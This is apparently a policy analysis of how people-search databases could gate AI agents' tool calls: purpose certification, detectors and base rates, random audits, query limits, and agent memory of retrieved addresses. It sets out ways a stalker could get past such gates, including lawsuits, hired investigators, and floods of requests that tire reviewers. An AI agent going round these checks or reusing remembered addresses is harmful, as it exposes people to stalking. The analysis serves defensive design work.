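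The registration rules apply from 24 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to offer the wallets. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 member states would miss the deadline. By December, a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, was saying practically no country would meet it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). So nobody knows yet how well the register will deal with false declarations.

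A people-search database could copy the data lists. A property manager that had registered to check applicants' addresses would then get only "match" or "no match", whatever its agent asked for. But the database would lack the wallet's best protection, which is that the owner sees each request before releasing anything. A database answers without asking the person the data describes. A registered use also describes a business in general and isn't linked to a particular lease, so a stalker who runs a real letting agency could truthfully register the same use as any other agency.

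### Vetted access to AI capabilities

AI developers face a similar problem with models that are good at hacking, since finding a flaw in software takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair or exploit it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving it to selected organisations to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

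In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. This works like tiered access, since a user whose request looks risky gets an answer from the weaker model instead of a refusal.

Vetting organisations has the same limit as credentialing data buyers, because an approved organisation can employ someone with other aims. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can monitor how a customer uses it and cut off access partway through a task. By the time a database refuses a stalker's next search, he may already have the address.

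### Three agents at one gate

A people-search database could combine these ideas by requiring a stated purpose and evidence for it, then returning nothing, a "match" or "no match" answer, or a full address.

A landlord's agent submits a woman's rental application and the address she wrote on it. A scanned signature is easy to forge, so the gate that checks the tool call sends a message to a phone number already in her file to confirm that she applied. If she says yes, the landlord learns whether the address is correct. If his agent then requests information about her relatives, the gate blocks the request.

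The investigator's agent submits his licence credential and a case number. The gate looks up the number in the court's index and checks that the case names the woman he is trying to find. If it does, the gate releases her current address once, for that case. In many American states, abuse survivors can join an address confidentiality programme, in which an official accepts court papers for them. If the woman is enrolled, the gate can return the official's address instead, and the investigator can deliver the papers there.

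If a stalker using an agent admits that he wants to get back in touch with a woman, he gets no information about her without her consent. If he claims to be a landlord, she receives a message about a flat she has never heard of, which stops the search and warns her.

He could also sue her, since a small claim costs little and gives him a real case number with her name on it. American courts generally don't let people serve papers in their own lawsuits, so the gate could release the address only to a licensed process server. That helps only if the court also keeps the address out of its file, because the server normally has to report the delivery address to the court.

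The stalker could also hire the investigator and invent a plausible case. If the case is real and the investigator is honest but careless, every check passes. The gate could still notify the woman as soon as it released her address, but some lawful searches depend on surprise, since a debtor who knows a process server is coming may leave. The gate could delay the notice for a few days in those cases, but a stalker would then also have those days before the woman was warned.

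### Who should certify the purpose

Four parties could vouch for the investigator's search, and each knows something different.

| Party | What it can vouch for | Why its word isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The real reason for the search | He may be lying |
| The deployer, the business that runs the agent for him | That he is its customer, and what is in its files on the case or lease | It earns money by serving him |
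| The developer that built the agent | Which software made the call, and that it passed on his request unchanged | It has usually seen neither the lease nor the lawsuit |
| The database | That the evidence matches an outside record | It earns money from searches and can't see his reason |

The user should certify the purpose, since only he knows it and existing laws can punish him for lying. Before the first search, his phone could ask him to sign a one-sentence statement, such as "Find this woman's current address to serve papers in case 1071". The agent shouldn't choose the purpose for him, since the dispute over medical records shows how easily a false purpose code can be accepted.

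The other parties should vouch only for facts they can see. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a "many hands" problem under the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties among model providers, those who build systems on the models, and deployers. Agents widen the gaps between what each of them knows, and rules that rely on providers to disclose information don't close them. A duty shared equally among all four parties would encourage each to assume that another had checked, much as Experian and US Info Search blamed each other over Ngo.

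The database operator should make the final decision, because only it can refuse a request before the data leaves its system. It should also be liable if it releases an address without checking the evidence. Otherwise, an operator that checks carefully will lose customers to one that doesn't.

Some agents run without anyone typing a request, such as a property company's agent that checks every new applicant overnight. The company then has to certify the purpose itself, and can attach each application as evidence. When a person asks a general-purpose assistant to search, the same company has often both developed and deployed the assistant. That company should identify the user to the database, as a reseller of credit reports must.

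### A million calls a day

A database can also look for improper calls among those that pass the gate. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 1,000,000 calls a day and 0.1% are improper. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of the improper calls and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper calls | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Proper calls | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
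| All calls | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged calls, or about 8%, are improper. The detector classifies about 99% of calls correctly, but most of its alarms are false because there are 999 proper calls for every improper one. If a person spent five minutes on each flagged call, the reviews would require about 113 people working eight hours a day.

Catching 99% of improper calls would raise the share of correct alarms only to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The database could therefore respond to a flag by automatically asking for evidence, such as a case number it can look up. Most honest users could supply it, and staff would only have to read the remaining cases.

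The assumption that the detector catches 90% is generous, and the flagged calls alone can't show how many it misses.

Random audits can measure this. If staff checked the evidence behind 1,000 randomly chosen calls a day, they would find about one improper call a day. After a month they would have around 30, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. Auditing only calls the detector had passed would show what it misses, but staff would find an improper one only about every ten days.

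Random audits also deter people who search repeatedly. Each call has a one in 1,000 chance of an audit, so someone who ran 600 improper searches, about as many as Marci Bakely's former boyfriend ran on her and her daughter, would have a 45% chance of at least one audit. Someone who searched once would almost certainly not be audited. The auditor would also have to open the court file or the lease, since the stated purpose will usually look legitimate.

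Query limits work best against bulk theft. With a limit of 50 records a day, a thief using one stolen login would need almost 11 years to copy the 200,000 driver records that hackers claimed to have taken in Florida. Per-account limits do little for the woman, because a stalker needs only one answer about her. A limit on searches about each person, counted across all customers, would protect her better. If the database allowed only three address checks about her each month, a stalker guessing among a town's 5,000 addresses would have a 0.06% chance per month of finding hers.

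Requests held for a person's approval should also count towards the limit. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization* warns that an attacker could send so many plausible requests that tired reviewers approve a bad one.

### Data the agent already has

The investigator's certificate expires after the search, but his agent may remember the address. If a different client asks him six months later where the woman lives, the agent could answer from memory without making a tool call, so the gate would have nothing to check. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization* acknowledges this gap.

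Kochar and colleagues built an assistant with three memory settings. It can discard each conversation when it ends, keep an archive that the user can read but the assistant can't use later, or keep transcripts without building a profile from them. An agent that looks people up could use the first setting to discard everything it retrieves from a restricted database. An investigator who used the agent to find an address would still have it in his case file, under whatever rules govern that file.

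Deletion is hard to verify, though. An investigator can check that the address has gone if the agent runs on his own computer, but if it runs on a company's servers, he has to trust the company. Kochar and colleagues also found that temporary chat modes kept conversations for a while, from 24 hours in Perplexity to 30 days in Claude. Google keeps everything that developers send to its Gemini models, and the answers, for 55 days to detect misuse, whatever the user prefers.

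The database could also attach the permitted purpose to the data. For example, it might return an address labeled "court case 1071 only, delete after 30 days", and the software around the model could refuse to reuse the address for anything else. The two most common protocols for agents have no field for such a label. Kochar and colleagues put users' preferences in a general-purpose field instead, but every recipient has to choose to respect them. In one of their tests, publishers that respected the preferences stopped logging an agent's searches, while the model provider's own log hardly changed. The seller's contract could make compliance with an address label a condition of access, and an auditor could test compliance by asking the agent about an old case.

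It is more reliable for the tool to return less information. The landlord's agent can't leak an address it never received, and "match" is of little use to anyone who doesn't know which address the landlord checked.

### People with good reasons and no licence

Requiring licences and case numbers will turn away some people who deserve an answer. Neither the credit reporting law nor the driver's privacy law lists journalism as a purpose, and a reporter checking whether a councillor lives in her district has no court case to cite. Stalkers could easily exploit an exception for anyone who claims to be a journalist, and licensing journalists would let the government decide who counts as one.

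Less revealing answers could solve part of the problem. The gate could return only whether the councillor's address is inside the district, without the street. If the reporter only wants an interview, the database could forward her message and let the councillor decide whether to reply. A pseudonym like the investigator's would also keep the reporter's name out of the search log.

Purpose is harder to check for abuse survivors because their requests look like a stalker's. A woman may need to know whether her former husband has moved closer, but a stalker could also ask "where does my ex-husband live now?" If she has a protective order, the gate can check the court record to confirm that the order protects her. A domestic violence organisation could vouch for the many survivors who never go to court.

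Even then, the gate could reveal to her only whether he lives within, say, ten miles of her home. It would have to keep her home fixed as the starting point, because anyone who could change that point and ask repeatedly could work out an address from the yes or no answers. The person asking could be the abuser, since some abusers obtain protective orders against their victims.

The main obstacle for small landlords is cost. A visit to the premises makes sense for a company that runs thousands of searches, but not for someone who lets one flat every two years. Such a landlord could avoid the database by asking the applicant for a digital document that confirms her address, as the European wallet is meant to allow. She would see the request, and he would not need an account with a data seller. He should still accept paper, because some applicants won't have the app.

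False alarms also probably affect some users more than others. A detector that looks for unusual behaviour has little history for someone who searches once a year, so small users may make up a large share of the 9,990 proper calls flagged each day. A database operator could publish separate false-alarm rates for small and large customers. It could also copy the European rule that a suspended organisation gets the reasons and a route of appeal within 24 hours.
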